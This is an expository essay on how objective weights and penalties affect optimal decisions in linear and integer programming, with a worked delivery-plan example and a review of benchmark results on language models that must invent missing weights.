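Dawes's result holds only if the measurements are on comparable scales and are not negatively correlated. Test scores and grades meet the second condition because good students tend to do well on both.

In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978), McClelland argues that decisions usually violate it. People don't need weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every goal. Once those options are gone, improving on one goal means giving something up on another. McClelland estimates that with two goals, the correlation between them across the remaining options is typically between −0.7 and −1. For the five delivery plans, it is −0.88.

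McClelland's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst rescales two goals to have equal variance, $r$ is the correlation between them, and the true weights are $w$ and $1-w$. The correlation between the true scores and the scores with equal weights is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{(1+r)/2}{1-2(1-r)\,w(1-w)}}.$$

If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the goals are uncorrelated, the correlation $\rho$ between the equally weighted scores and the true scores is 0.89. If the correlation $r$ between the goals is −0.93, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in the true scores. McClelland calculates that at this value of $r$, ignoring the less important goal is better than weighting both equally once the larger true weight exceeds 0.58.

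The weights also matter less when the options include a good compromise. In one of McClelland's examples, an option scores 0.92 out of 1 on both goals, and most weights lead to a choice close to it. At the other extreme, every gain on one goal means an equal loss on the other. The choice then jumps from one end of the list to the opposite end as soon as the larger weight moves from one goal to the other.

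*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) describes a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes, whose true weights ranged from 81 down to 1. Scores based on equal weights had a correlation of 0.752 with the true scores over all the options, but only 0.514 over the 100 options that no other option beat. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the right order but the wrong sizes, had correlations of 0.970 over all the options and 0.959 over those 100. This is encouraging for language models, which probably get the order of the weights right more often than their sizes when the request gives an order.

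However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Stillwell and Edwards's example of four cars, the true scores and the equal-weight scores have a correlation of 0.90, but using equal weights still leads to the wrong car, with a true score 17.3% below the best. Conversely, a low correlation can do little harm, as in the delivery example. If the company's true weight on lateness is three times its weight on cost, equal-weight scores account for only about 20% of the variance in the true scores. Using equal weights leads to plan C instead of plan D, but the difference is only about $13 by the company's standard. McClelland acknowledges this limitation, since the weights are meant for making a decision rather than scoring every option accurately.

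Both sides of the debate cite the same case. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, while critics worried about injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, weighted the two goals equally. According to Dawes, this led to a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to cause injury. But McClelland points out that the two goals had a correlation of −0.98. The old bullet was worse on both counts, so other weights could also have led to an improvement. The result doesn't show that equal weights picked the best of the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both goals.

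### Comparing people with language models

Random error does less harm if the weights are right on average. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated people whose judgements were unbiased but noisy. For at least some levels of noise, the numerical weights from these simulated people led to better decisions than weights based only on the order of the criteria. A manager's guesses about the cost of a late order might well be centred on real losses, such as refunds and lost customers. When a language model invents a penalty from the delivery request alone, there is no reason to expect the average over many runs to be close to the company's actual cost.

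A manager can also explain the penalty, and the company can hold the manager responsible for it. A language model can write an explanation too, but a second run could justify a different penalty just as fluently, and neither run is accountable for the effect on customers.

Run-to-run variability is much easier to measure in language models than in people. If the logarithms of the penalties are roughly normally distributed, 100 runs are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 7%, and they cost very little. Ten sessions with one manager would give an error of about 24%, even if the manager forgot the earlier answers before each session. Asking 100 managers once each would be quicker, but their answers would also differ because they disagree about what the company should do.

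Some of the variation in people's weights is useful. A manager who sets the penalty at $30, sees five late orders in plan B and raises it to $60 would look unstable in a test-retest study, but may have learned what the company can tolerate. A second run of the same request includes no plan or complaints to learn from, so the same change does not reflect such learning.

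## When does a change in the weights change the optimal decision?

People and language models both vary in the weights they write, but different weights often lead to the same plan. In the delivery example, a little algebra shows which changes in the penalty lead to a different plan.

### Breakpoints in the delivery example

The score of each plan is a straight line in the penalty $w$. Plan A scores $1000 + 10w$ and plan B scores $1100 + 5w$, so A is better as long as $w$ is below 20. In general, two plans tie at the penalty

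$$w = \frac{\text{extra cost of the dearer plan}}{\text{number of late orders it prevents}},$$

which is the price of preventing one late order by switching plans. Switching from A to B costs 20 dollars per late order prevented. From B to C the price is 150/3 = 50 dollars, and from C to D it is 350/2 = 175 dollars. The solver makes each switch once the penalty exceeds its price.

| Penalty per late order | Best plan | Cost | Late orders |
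|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20 | A | $1000 | 10 |
| $20 to $50 | B | $1100 | 5 |
| $50 to $175 | C | $1250 | 2 |
| Above $175 | D | $1600 | 0 |

A tie between two plans is a breakpoint only if no other plan does better there. For instance, plans A and C tie at $31.25, but B does better, scoring $56.25 less than either.

Penalties of $55 and $170 lead to the same plan because no breakpoint lies between them, while $49 and $51 are on either side of one.

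Raising the penalty can never lead to more late orders. Suppose plan $x$ is best at the penalty $w_1$ and plan $y$ is best at a higher penalty $w_2$. Then

$$\text{cost}(x) + w_1\,\text{late}(x) \le \text{cost}(y) + w_1\,\text{late}(y),$$
$$\text{cost}(y) + w_2\,\text{late}(y) \le \text{cost}(x) + w_2\,\text{late}(x).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs gives $(w_2 - w_1)(\text{late}(y) - \text{late}(x)) \le 0$, so $y$ has no more late orders than $x$. If a run with a higher penalty produces a plan with more late orders, the runs must also differ in something else, such as a constraint or the gap at which the solver stopped.

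The same argument limits the number of breakpoints. The number of late orders falls by at least one at each breakpoint, so a company with 200 orders a day has at most 200 breakpoints, even if it has billions of possible plans.

### A plan that no penalty selects

Plan E is missing from the table, although no other plan beats it on both cost and lateness. If the company used plan B on two days out of three and plan C on the third, it would average four late orders a day, the same as E, and spend an average of $1150 a day, $50 less than E. This mixture therefore scores better than E at any penalty. Its score is an average of the scores of B and C, so at least one of those two plans scores as well as the mixture or better, and so beats E.

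Plans like E are unsupported. On a graph of cost against late orders, E lies above the straight line from B to C. More generally, *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) explains that unsupported outcomes lie inside the convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing every possible outcome) and that weighted sums only find outcomes on its boundary.

A cap of four late orders selects E, but if every run of the request produces a weighted sum of cost and late orders, the company will never see E, no matter how much the penalty varies between runs.

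The company's loss from this is limited. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026), which proves results that specialists treat as known, shows that when two positive goals are minimised, some weighted sum always finds a plan that is at least as good as the unsupported one on one goal and at most twice as high on the other. For plan E, the proof sets the weight on cost to 1/1200 and the weight on late orders to 1/4, so E scores exactly 2. The best plan under these weights scores at most 2, so neither its cost nor its number of late orders can be more than double E's, and it can't be worse than E on both. These weights amount to a penalty of $300 per late order and select plan D. Plan C is a closer substitute, since it costs $50 more than E and has two fewer late orders.

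### Stability regions

The same reasoning works for any number of goals. If $f_r(p)$ is the value of goal $r$ under plan $p$, then $p$ is optimal for the weights $\lambda$ when

$$\sum_r \lambda_r f_r(p) \le \sum_r \lambda_r f_r(q) \quad \text{for every plan } q.$$

If the constraints stay fixed, the available plans and the values $f_r$ do too, so each of these conditions is linear in the weights. The sets of weights that satisfy all of them form the stability region of $p$. This region is convex because any mixture of two sets of weights that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it. Bachtler proves that the regions together cover the whole space of weights if every set of weights has an optimal solution and the outcomes satisfy a mild technical condition. The regions of two plans with different outcomes share at most a boundary, where the plans tie.

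The set of penalties at which a plan is optimal is convex. If plan C is optimal at penalties of $55 and $170, it is therefore optimal at every penalty in between, and there is no need to solve the problem again at $100. With two or more penalties, the guarantee covers only points on the straight line between the tested ones. Suppose one run sets penalties of $10 and $1000 for two kinds of violation, another sets $1000 and $10, and the same plan is optimal in both. That plan is also optimal at the arithmetic means, $505 and $505, but it might not be optimal at the geometric means, $100 and $100.

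Some regions contain only a single weight. A plan with four late orders and a cost of exactly $1150 would tie with B and C at a penalty of $50 and lose to one of them at any other penalty. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (Bachtler, Fritz and Ruzika, 2026) gives an example with two goals to minimise when connecting five points in a network. Three solutions tie when both goals have a weight of one half, and the one whose outcome lies between the other two is optimal at no other weight. A solution is optimal for more than a single weight only if its outcome is a corner of the convex hull. To select any other solution, a language model would have to write exactly the right number, and the solver could still return a solution that ties with it.

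If a run changes a constraint, the penalty ranges in which each plan is optimal can change too. With a cap of four late orders, only plans E, C and D remain feasible. E is optimal below $25, C from $25 to $175, and D above $175. Two runs could both set a penalty of $10 and still get different plans, A without the cap and E with it.

### Breakpoints in a linear program

The variables in a linear program can take fractional values, so there can be infinitely many feasible plans. We can't list them all, but we can still find the breakpoints with algebra. Let the constraints be $Ax = b$, which has $m$ equations, and $x \ge 0$. The objective has coefficients $c + \lambda d$, where $c$ contains the costs, $d$ contains the contributions to lateness, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, picks $m$ of the variables, called a basis, and sets the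 rest to zero. The equations then determine the values of the $m$ basic variables.

Let the matrix $B$ (no relation to plan B) contain the columns of $A$ that belong to the basis, let $c_B$ and $d_B$ contain the matching entries of $c$ and $d$, and let $A_j$ be the column for variable $j$. The basis is optimal if

$$r_j(\lambda) = (c_j - c_B B^{-1} A_j) + \lambda\,(d_j - d_B B^{-1} A_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

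The reduced cost $r_j$ is the change in the score per unit of variable $j$ added to the plan, after the basic variables adjust to keep the equations true. If no reduced cost is negative, no such addition improves the plan. The penalty doesn't appear in the constraints, so changing it can't make the plan infeasible, and the only condition to check is that no reduced cost is negative.

Call the two brackets $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. Solving each inequality for $\lambda$ gives the interval

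$$\max_{j:\,\beta_j > 0} \frac{-\alpha_j}{\beta_j} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \min_{j:\,\beta_j < 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{-\beta_j}.$$

(Where $\beta_j$ is zero, $\alpha_j$ must not be negative.)

The delivery example becomes a linear program if the company can use different plans on different days. The variables are then the shares of days on which it uses each plan, and the only equation is that the shares add up to one. A basis is a single plan. For plan B, the reduced costs of the other four plans are

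$$r_A = -100 + 5\lambda, \quad r_E = 100 - \lambda, \quad r_C = 150 - 3\lambda, \quad r_D = 500 - 5\lambda.$$

The first requires a penalty of at least $20. The other three require penalties of at most $100, $50 and $100, so plan B is optimal from $20 to $50, as before. For plan E, the lower limit is above the upper limit, so no penalty makes it optimal.

The parametric simplex method uses these intervals to find every breakpoint in order. It starts at a penalty of zero, where plan A is best, and raises the penalty until a reduced cost reaches zero. B's reduced cost reaches zero first, at $20, while those of C, E and D would reach it at $31.25, $33.33 and $60. The method then makes B the new basis and continues, switching to C at $50 and to D at $175.

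The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of linear programs by Murty that have $2^{n/2}$ different solutions as one parameter changes, where $n$ is the number of variables. With 100 variables, that is more than $10^{15}$ solutions. Murty's programs have the parameter in the constraints, but similar ones exist with the parameter in the objective.

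Many solvers can report ranges of this kind for a linear program. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) describes the analysis as giving the range over which one cost coefficient can vary while the current solution stays optimal. But an objective weight often appears in many coefficients. If a formulation has a variable for the lateness of each of 200 orders and gives each one a penalty of 30, the solver reports 200 ranges, each of which assumes that the other 199 penalties stay at 30. None of these ranges shows what happens if the language model writes 40 everywhere. A simple fix is to add a variable $L$ for total lateness, a constraint that sets $L$ equal to the sum of the 200 variables, and a single term $30L$ in the objective in place of the separate penalties. The range for the coefficient of $L$ is then the range for the penalty.

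### Ranges when solutions tie or bases overlap

The solver calculates the range in the report for a particular basis. One plan can have several bases when the solution is degenerate, meaning that at least one basic variable is zero. The range can then depend on which zero-valued variables the solver includes in the basis.

Suppose the delivery company still mixes plans across days but also limits its average daily cost to $1100. Plan B uses the budget exactly, so the variable for unspent money is zero. There are now two equations and therefore two basic variables, but only the share of plan B is above zero. The other basic variable could be any of the following:

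| Other basic variable | Range of penalties for this basis |
|---|---|
| Unspent money | $20 to $50 |
| Share of plan A | $20 and above |
| Share of plan C | $50 and above |

With this budget, the company can't afford to use C or D often enough to do better than plan B on average, so B is optimal at every penalty of $20 or more. If the penalty is $30, the solver might end with either of the first two bases, one of which gives the correct range while the other gives a false breakpoint at $50. The actual breakpoint could be anywhere beyond the reported range, or might not exist.

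*Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) shows that when the parameter is in the constraints, the basis has to change at every breakpoint, but a problem with no breakpoints can still need arbitrarily many bases. A range calculated from a degenerate solution is therefore reliable inside its limits, but the plan may stay the same outside them.

Ranges can also mislead when solutions tie. At a penalty of exactly $50 in the original example, a solver may return B with a range of $20 to $50 or C with a range of $50 to $175. Both ranges are correct, but a reader who sees only one could conclude that the penalty has no room to rise (from B's range) or no room to fall (from C's). A range that ends exactly at the current penalty is a sign of a tie or of degeneracy, and solving again slightly above and below that penalty shows which.

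### Why integer problems need repeated solving

Most planning problems include yes-or-no choices, and ranges from a linear program don't apply to these problems. Solvers usually handle such choices by branch and bound. They drop the whole-number requirement, solve the resulting linear program and, if the solution contains fractions, split the problem into subproblems that rule those fractions out. The final plan comes from the linear program of one subproblem, so ranges computed from that program account only for alternatives in the same subproblem.

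Suppose a solver split the delivery example into two parts, one with plan C and one with the other four plans, though it would not need to split such a small problem. At a penalty of $30, it finds plan B in the part without C. Among those four plans, B is optimal from $20 to $100, but its true upper limit is $50, where plan C becomes better than B.

*Position Paper* (2026) discusses how robust a solver's plan is to changes in the data and cites several attempts to improve this analysis. Yi and Lu vary one parameter at a time until the current integer solution stops being optimal. Dawande and Hooker derive conditions under which changes to the data will not worsen the score by more than a chosen amount.

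When a weight changes, planners often just solve the problem again. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) gives the example of OptiGuide, a system in Microsoft's cloud supply chain that solves the problem again for each what-if question. The paper's own method stores the subproblems from one solve and reuses them to calculate a lower limit on the best score after the data change. If plan B scores 1325 at a new penalty and the lower limit is 1324, no plan can beat B by more than one dollar, so planners don't have to solve the problem again. If the limit is 1250, another plan might beat B by up to 75 dollars.

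When Deza and colleagues changed one number at a time, the limits were typically within a small fraction of a percent of the true best score. On a graphics processor, the method reached a limit of the same quality about 2,000 to 240,000 times as fast as Gurobi. When they changed many numbers at once, they changed each by only 1% to 10%. The proven limit on the error grows with the size of the change, and two runs of a language model could write penalties that differ by a factor of three, so the method may work less well for comparing runs.

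### The two-goal search

For an integer problem with two goals, dichotomic search finds all the breakpoints using only repeated solves. *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) traces the method to Aneja and Nair, who published it in 1979, and to Cohon. Nemesch and colleagues point out that researchers on databases and on packing problems invented it independently.

The search starts with the best plan for each goal on its own. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) uses the two lexicographic optima, where the other goal breaks any ties. This avoids starting from a $1000 plan with 12 late orders when another $1000 plan has 10. In the delivery example, the starting plans are A and D.

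The search then calculates the penalty at which these two plans tie and solves the problem at that penalty. If the solver finds a better plan, the search repeats this step for the new plan paired with each of the first two. If it doesn't, that penalty is a breakpoint.

| Pair | Penalty at which they tie | Their score | Best plan at that penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | $60 | 1600 | C, with 1370 | Search A–C and C–D |
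| A and C | $31.25 | 1312.50 | B, with 1256.25 | Search A–B and B–C |
| A and B | $20 | 1200 | A and B | Breakpoint |
| B and C | $50 | 1350 | B and C | Breakpoint |
| C and D | $175 | 1600 | C and D | Breakpoint |

The search takes seven solves, including one for each starting plan. Nemesch and colleagues give a range of $2n-1$ to $3n-2$ solves for $n$ plans, so four plans need between seven and ten. The extra solves occur when the solver returns a plan that only ties with the pair, like the hypothetical one with four late orders at $1150. The search never finds Plan E because it uses only weighted sums.

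The search depends on the solver finding the true optimum. At a penalty of $31.25, plans A and C score about 4% worse than plan B. If the solver is set to stop at a gap of 5%, it may return A or C, and the search would then record a breakpoint at $31.25 and never find B. Bazgan and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, adapted the search for solvers with a guaranteed limit on their error. If the solver always returns a plan that scores within a factor $\beta$ of the best, the search finds a set of plans that contains, for every penalty, one within a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)\beta$, where the user chooses how small to make $\varepsilon$.

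### Three or more goals

With a third goal, the breakpoint for one penalty depends on the other penalty. Suppose the delivery company also penalises emissions at $v$ dollars per kilogram, and plan C emits 10 kilograms more than plan B for each of the three late orders it prevents, or 30 kilograms in total. Then C scores better than B only if

$$w > 50 + 10v.$$

The boundary between the two plans is now a line in the plane of $w$ and $v$ instead of a point.

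Varying one penalty at a time can miss this boundary. Suppose a run produces penalties of $55 per late order and $0.20 per kilogram. These favour C over B because the late-order penalty is above the boundary of $52. Lowering the late-order penalty to $53 still favours C, and so does raising the per-kilogram penalty to $0.40, which moves the boundary to $54. Making both changes favours B, because $53 is below $54. *Position Paper* lists such interactions between parameters as an unsolved difficulty for intervals that vary one parameter at a time.

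The stability regions are convex polygons when there are two penalties, and convex polyhedra when there are more. Methods for finding all the regions are called weight-set decomposition. According to Nemesch and colleagues, most start with one plan and trace the edges of its region by changing the weights along straight lines. Each line requires a two-goal search. When the method finds a new plan, it traces that plan's region too, and it stops when the regions fill the weight space.

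Another group of methods builds up the best possible score as a function of the weights. Each known plan's score forms a flat surface over the space of weights, and the lowest surface at each point gives the best score so far. These methods solve the problem at the corners of the combined surface, where several known plans tie. If a solve finds a better plan, they add its surface and recalculate the corners.

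The search can stop when no corner gives an improvement. Over any region where one known plan has the lowest score, the best known score is linear in the weights. The true best score is concave, since it is the minimum of linear functions. The best known score minus the true best score is therefore convex, so its largest value over the region is at a corner. If this difference is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere, and no undiscovered plan would improve the score at any set of weights.

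*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* extends the search to any number of goals. All of these methods need more computation as the number of regions grows. Grid methods instead solve the problem at a grid of weights, and guarantee that one of the resulting plans is close to optimal for any weights in between.

### Penalties that act as hard constraints

Any penalty above $175 selects the same plan as a hard constraint that forbids late orders. Penalties generally have a threshold of this kind. Let $z(u)$ be the lowest cost at which the company can keep its total violation of a constraint to at most $u$ units. A penalty reproduces the hard constraint if no violation saves more than it costs, which requires

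$$w \ge \max_{u > 0} \frac{z(0) - z(u)}{u}.$$

For the constraint "no late orders", allowing two late orders saves 350 dollars, or 175 dollars per late order. Allowing five saves 100 dollars per late order, and allowing ten saves 60, so the threshold is the largest of these, 175. At the threshold itself there can be a tie.

In a linear program, the first small violation of a constraint saves the most per unit, and later ones save the same or less. The threshold for the penalty is therefore the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the minimum cost falls as the constraint is first loosened. Solvers usually report shadow prices for linear programs, so checking whether a penalty is above the threshold takes no extra work.

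For integer problems, the shadow price from the linear version can be too low a penalty to enforce a cap. An example is the cap of four late orders, with a penalty on each late order beyond the fourth. If the company could mix plans across days, it could average four late orders at a cost of $1150, and allowing a fifth would save $50, so the shadow price is $50. But if it has to pick one plan, it must use plan E at $1200 to keep to the cap, and allowing a fifth late order would save $100 by letting it use plan B at $1100. A penalty of $60 is above the shadow price but below that $100 saving, so the solver returns plan B and breaks the cap.

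A penalty of $120 on each late order after the fourth makes E optimal. The earlier result still holds, because it covered only penalties on every late order. Two runs could therefore both include a $120 penalty for late orders but lead to different decisions, E if the penalty starts with the fifth late order and C if it starts with the first.

### Weights that reproduce a lexicographic order

A lexicographic order cannot select plan E. Bachtler proves that a lexicographic optimum is always a corner of the convex hull and that, if there are finitely many corners, some set of positive weights selects only that optimum's outcome. For the five delivery plans, any penalty above $175 selects the same plan as a lexicographic order that puts lateness first.

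One can choose weights without knowing the plans by making the penalty for each violation larger than the most that could be saved on all less important objectives. The costs of the five plans span $600, so a penalty of $601 per late order always puts lateness first. Suppose the company adds a more important tier, such as late medical deliveries, and the number of ordinary late orders can vary by up to ten. The penalty for a late medical delivery must then exceed the penalties for ten late orders plus the full range of costs, which is $10 \times 601 + 600 = 6610$ dollars.

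Two recent scheduling systems use large penalties for this purpose. *TaxoConf* (Ji, Bao and Gan, 2026) describes a tool that arranges conference papers into sessions and turns some hard constraints into penalties if no schedule can meet them all. When every penalty outweighs the goal of grouping related papers, the solver minimises the violations first. With several penalties, it minimises their weighted sum, so their relative sizes still determine which constraints the schedule breaks. The tool never needed this fallback on the paper's four benchmark conferences.

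In *A Two-Stage Optimization Framework for Real-World Large-Scale University Course Timetabling*, Liu, Wei and Li (2026) put one large weight on all scheduling conflicts in a timetable with 3,073 course groups. They note that a finite weight expresses a priority but doesn't guarantee a strict lexicographic order. In a timetable this large, many small improvements in how well it fits people's preferred times could add up to more than the penalty for one conflict.

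Making the weights very large guards against this but causes numerical problems. If each tier can have up to 1,000 violations, every additional tier multiplies the largest penalty by 1,001. Starting from $601, three tiers need a top penalty of about $602 million, and five need about $600 trillion. With five tiers, a single top-tier violation makes the total so large that adjacent double-precision numbers are about 12 cents apart. With 1,000 such violations, they are $128 apart, so the computer can no longer distinguish many cheaper plans from more expensive ones.

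Solver tolerances cause trouble much sooner. Solvers treat a variable as a whole number if it is close enough, often within 0.00001. At a penalty of $602 million, an error of that size changes the objective by about $6,000, which is ten times the difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive delivery plans.

The gap is a problem even for a penalty of $1 million. Suppose plan D is unavailable, so at least two orders will be late. Plan C then scores 2,001,250, and a gap of 0.01% allows the solver to stop within about $200 of the best score. It could return a plan with the same two late orders and a cost of $1450, and report it as optimal within its tolerance. Minimising the tiers one after another avoids this, because the solver then applies its tolerance to the cost alone.

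## Have invented weights been seen to change real decisions?

The delivery company's five plans are made up, so they show only that an invented weight can change a decision. Goel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this happens in practice. Their benchmark, SoftOR, contains 355 planning requests with soft constraints. Of these, 340 rank the preferences in tiers or treat them as equally important, so a correct formulation needs no numerical weights. The other 15 are the nurse-scheduling problems, where the best roster depends on weights that the request leaves out.

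### Nurse rosters without the weights

A roster specifies which nurse works which shift on each day. It has to respect rules about working hours, weekends and days off, and the best roster that does so minimises

$$V_1 + 2V_2 + 3V_3 + 100\,U + O.$$

Here $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ count the broken shift requests that a nurse "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". $U$ counts the missing nurses across all shifts, and $O$ counts the surplus ones. The language model has to infer any penalties from these phrases and from the statement that understaffing is "far more serious" than overstaffing. This wording doesn't seem to specify how serious a surplus nurse is compared with a broken request.

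Goel and colleagues score each roster with the published weights and subtract the published optimum. A difference of zero means the invented weights did not make the roster worse by the benchmark's standard.

They tested five methods that use a solver, all with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at temperature zero. In code generation, the language model writes the solver program directly. In step-by-step reasoning, it writes out the mathematics first. ORThought adds as many as three rounds of debugging, and Chain-of-Experts passes the problem between several agents. In ASTOR, which Goel and colleagues developed, the language model writes the formulation in a restricted formal language, and ordinary software translates it into Gurobi code. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which the programs contained the published weights.

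| Method | Matched the optimum | 1–2 points worse | 3–6 points worse | No valid roster | Matched, weights supplied | No valid roster, weights supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| ORThought | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| ASTOR | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

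Without the weights, 32 of the 73 valid rosters were worse than the optimum. The largest loss was six points, which is small compared with the 100-point penalty for leaving one position empty on one shift. When Gemini had to write the roster without a solver, only two of its 15 rosters were valid, and they were 407 and 897 points worse than the optimum.

Weights that look reasonable can still lead to a one-point loss. Suppose one roster breaks a single request that a nurse "strongly prefers", and another breaks four that nurses "slightly prefer". With the published weights, their penalties are 3 and 4. If the language model writes 1, 3 and 5 for the three phrases, the penalties become 5 and 4, so the solver picks the second roster, which is one point worse by the published weights. That choice could affect five nurses, since one gets the requested shift and the other four don't.

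The four methods that always returned a valid roster had the same average staffing coverage to one decimal place, so they differed mostly in whose requests they broke.

### The same problems with the weights supplied

Goel and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the weights supplied. The language model wrote a placeholder for each weight, and software replaced the placeholders with 1, 2, 3 and 100 before the solver ran. All 65 valid rosters matched the optimum. In 27 of the 32 cases where a method had previously missed the optimum, the same method now reached it. In the other five, it failed to produce a valid roster.

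This is strong evidence that the missing weights caused the losses. The language model wrote new programs for the second experiment, so mistakes elsewhere in the code could also have changed, but it is unlikely that such mistakes caused the losses and then disappeared in all 27 cases.

The placeholders may also have affected the structure of the formulations, because a program with a slot for each weight more or less has to use a weighted sum. Without the slots, the language model could have put staffing first in a lexicographic order, or made the penalty grow with the square of the number of missing nurses. Some of the losses may therefore come from how a formulation combined the goals rather than from the values of the weights.

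Time limits probably don't explain the losses. The solver had an hour for each problem, and every program had to include reporting code that prints a roster only if Gurobi marks it as optimal. A program that ran out of time would therefore count as a failure instead of printing a roster that is one point worse.

Time limits could explain some of the failures, though. Eight of the ten failures with supplied weights were on the same two problems, and every method had solved both with invented weights. The published weights may make those two problems slower to solve. Goel and colleagues don't break down the failures by cause, so this is a guess.

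The solver's tolerance could account for some of the small losses. Gurobi's default is 0.01% of the score, and Goel and colleagues don't state which tolerance these runs used. On average, about 5% of the required positions in the rosters were unfilled, so the penalty for understaffing can make up much of the score. Suppose a program adds 1,000 points for each missing nurse and the best roster is 20 nurses short. The score is then above 20,000, and the solver may stop at a roster two points worse than the best one. The invented weight would still cause the loss, but a tighter tolerance would fix it without changing the weight.

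### What the nurse experiment can't settle

Each method attempted each problem once, with a fixed seed, so the experiment shows that invented weights can change a roster, but not how much the weights vary between runs. On three of the 15 problems, all five methods missed the optimum by exactly the same amount. The same language model wrote all the formulations, so it may have written similar weights each time. If so, another run would probably miss the optimum by the same amount. The paper doesn't print the invented weights, but Goel and colleagues say they have released the raw outputs of every run, so somebody could extract the weights from the saved programs.

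It is also debatable whether the 32 rosters are mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that other weights would also fit the phrases, and that 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would put the preferences in the same order. With those weights, breaking four slight preferences adds 12 penalty points and breaking one strong preference adds 86, so the roster that was one point worse in the example above would be much better. No hospital used any of these rosters, and the benchmark's weights are a convention, not a measurement of how much a broken request affects a nurse. The experiment does show that leaving out the weights changed the decision, whether or not the new decision was worse.

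### Adding cost to ranked preferences

Even when a request ranks preferences, their weights can be arbitrary if a language model adds the preferences to a cost. Goel and colleagues give the example of a nurse, Alice, who has to work at least 16 hours in eight-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work on Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work on Thursday, while her manager wants to minimise her hours.

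With penalties of 3 and 1 for breaking her strong and slight preferences, a weighted sum gives her Monday and Tuesday, because a Thursday shift would add eight hours of work and avoid a penalty of only 1. A lexicographic order that puts her preferences first gives her Thursday as well. So does a weighted sum with penalties of 30 and 10, because the penalty for leaving out Thursday then outweighs the eight extra hours. The ratio between the penalties is the same in both weighted sums, but the second gives each hour of work less weight relative to her preferences.

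The same thing happened in LexiBench, the part of SoftOR that Goel and colleagues wrote from scratch. It has 75 problems with ranked or equal preferences, and some of them use cost to break ties. The prompts specify a strict order of priority, with any tie-break last. ASTOR solved 69. In five of the six it got wrong, the language model had added cost to the preferences in a weighted sum, and the solver traded preferences for lower cost. In the sixth, the model ranked the preferences the wrong way round.

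One of these problems asked for a laptop that met as many as possible of five equally important wishes, with ties going to the cheaper laptop. The best laptop met four wishes, but ASTOR's choice met three. This can happen if, for example, a formulation adds 100 penalty points for each unmet wish and one point for each dollar of the price. A laptop that meets one wish fewer then wins if it is more than $100 cheaper. Making the penalty for each unmet wish larger than the difference between the highest and lowest prices would have prevented this.

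The other methods tended to make the opposite mistake, meeting the right preferences but not choosing the cheapest of the tied options. On LexiBench, this happened in five of the eight wrong answers from code generation and ten of the 12 from step-by-step reasoning.

Structural changes don't always affect the decision. In SoftOR's 180 travel-planning problems, ASTOR turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints, and 11 of these changes were harmless. It also turned five of 116 hard constraints into preferences without causing a failure. Over the whole benchmark, ASTOR solved 88.5% of the problems, compared with 84.8% for Chain-of-Experts and 83.7% for code generation.

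### Simulated conversations

The language models in SoftOR received no feedback on whether anyone liked the result. In ParetoChat, the tool from Just Eat Takeaway, a user can react to a solution and ask for another, and a language model turns each request into new weights, priorities or targets. Ceyhan tested it with a simulated user, also a language model, that had to find the solution that scored highest on a hidden formula. The simulated user could look up the score of any solution that ParetoChat showed it.

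In one set of simulations, with 30 runs for each type of problem, the hidden formula was a weighted sum with random weights, so the right answer was known and ParetoChat could have reached it by using the same weights. The knapsack problems ask which items to pack within a weight limit, and the partitioning problems ask which groups to choose so that every element is in exactly one of them. The table shows the number of efficient outcomes, which are combinations of goal values where no goal can be improved without worsening another. It also shows the average shortfall as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst efficient outcomes.

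| Problem | Average number of efficient outcomes | Runs that found the best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, two goals | 162 | 15 of 30 | 0.8% |
| Knapsack, three goals | 4,928 | 1 of 30 | 4.2% |
| Knapsack, four goals | 2,155 | 5 of 30 | 6.5% |
| Partitioning, two goals | 62 | 20 of 30 | 0.4% |

ParetoChat rarely found the best of the thousands of efficient outcomes, but it usually came close. On the partitioning problems, it found the best outcome more often than either of the two established interactive methods that Ceyhan tested, but a few bad runs made its average rank worse than theirs.

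Some of the shortfall comes from the simulated user stopping early, after looking at only five or six solutions on average. When Ceyhan told it to make at least 15 attempts, the number of runs that found the best outcome rose from one to nine with three goals and from five to seven with four. The user still sometimes stopped before 15. The results therefore depend on the whole conversation, not just on how words are translated into weights. Ceyhan ran each combination of problem and hidden weights twice but reports only pooled results, which don't show how much the two runs differed.

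### Courier assignments at Just Eat Takeaway

Ceyhan also applied ParetoChat to historical data from the company's dispatch system, which assigns orders to couriers. The live system combines its goals using weights or priorities that the company chooses in advance. ParetoChat helps staff see what different settings would do, so its weights could eventually influence real deliveries, but these results come from two past snapshots, each from a different city.

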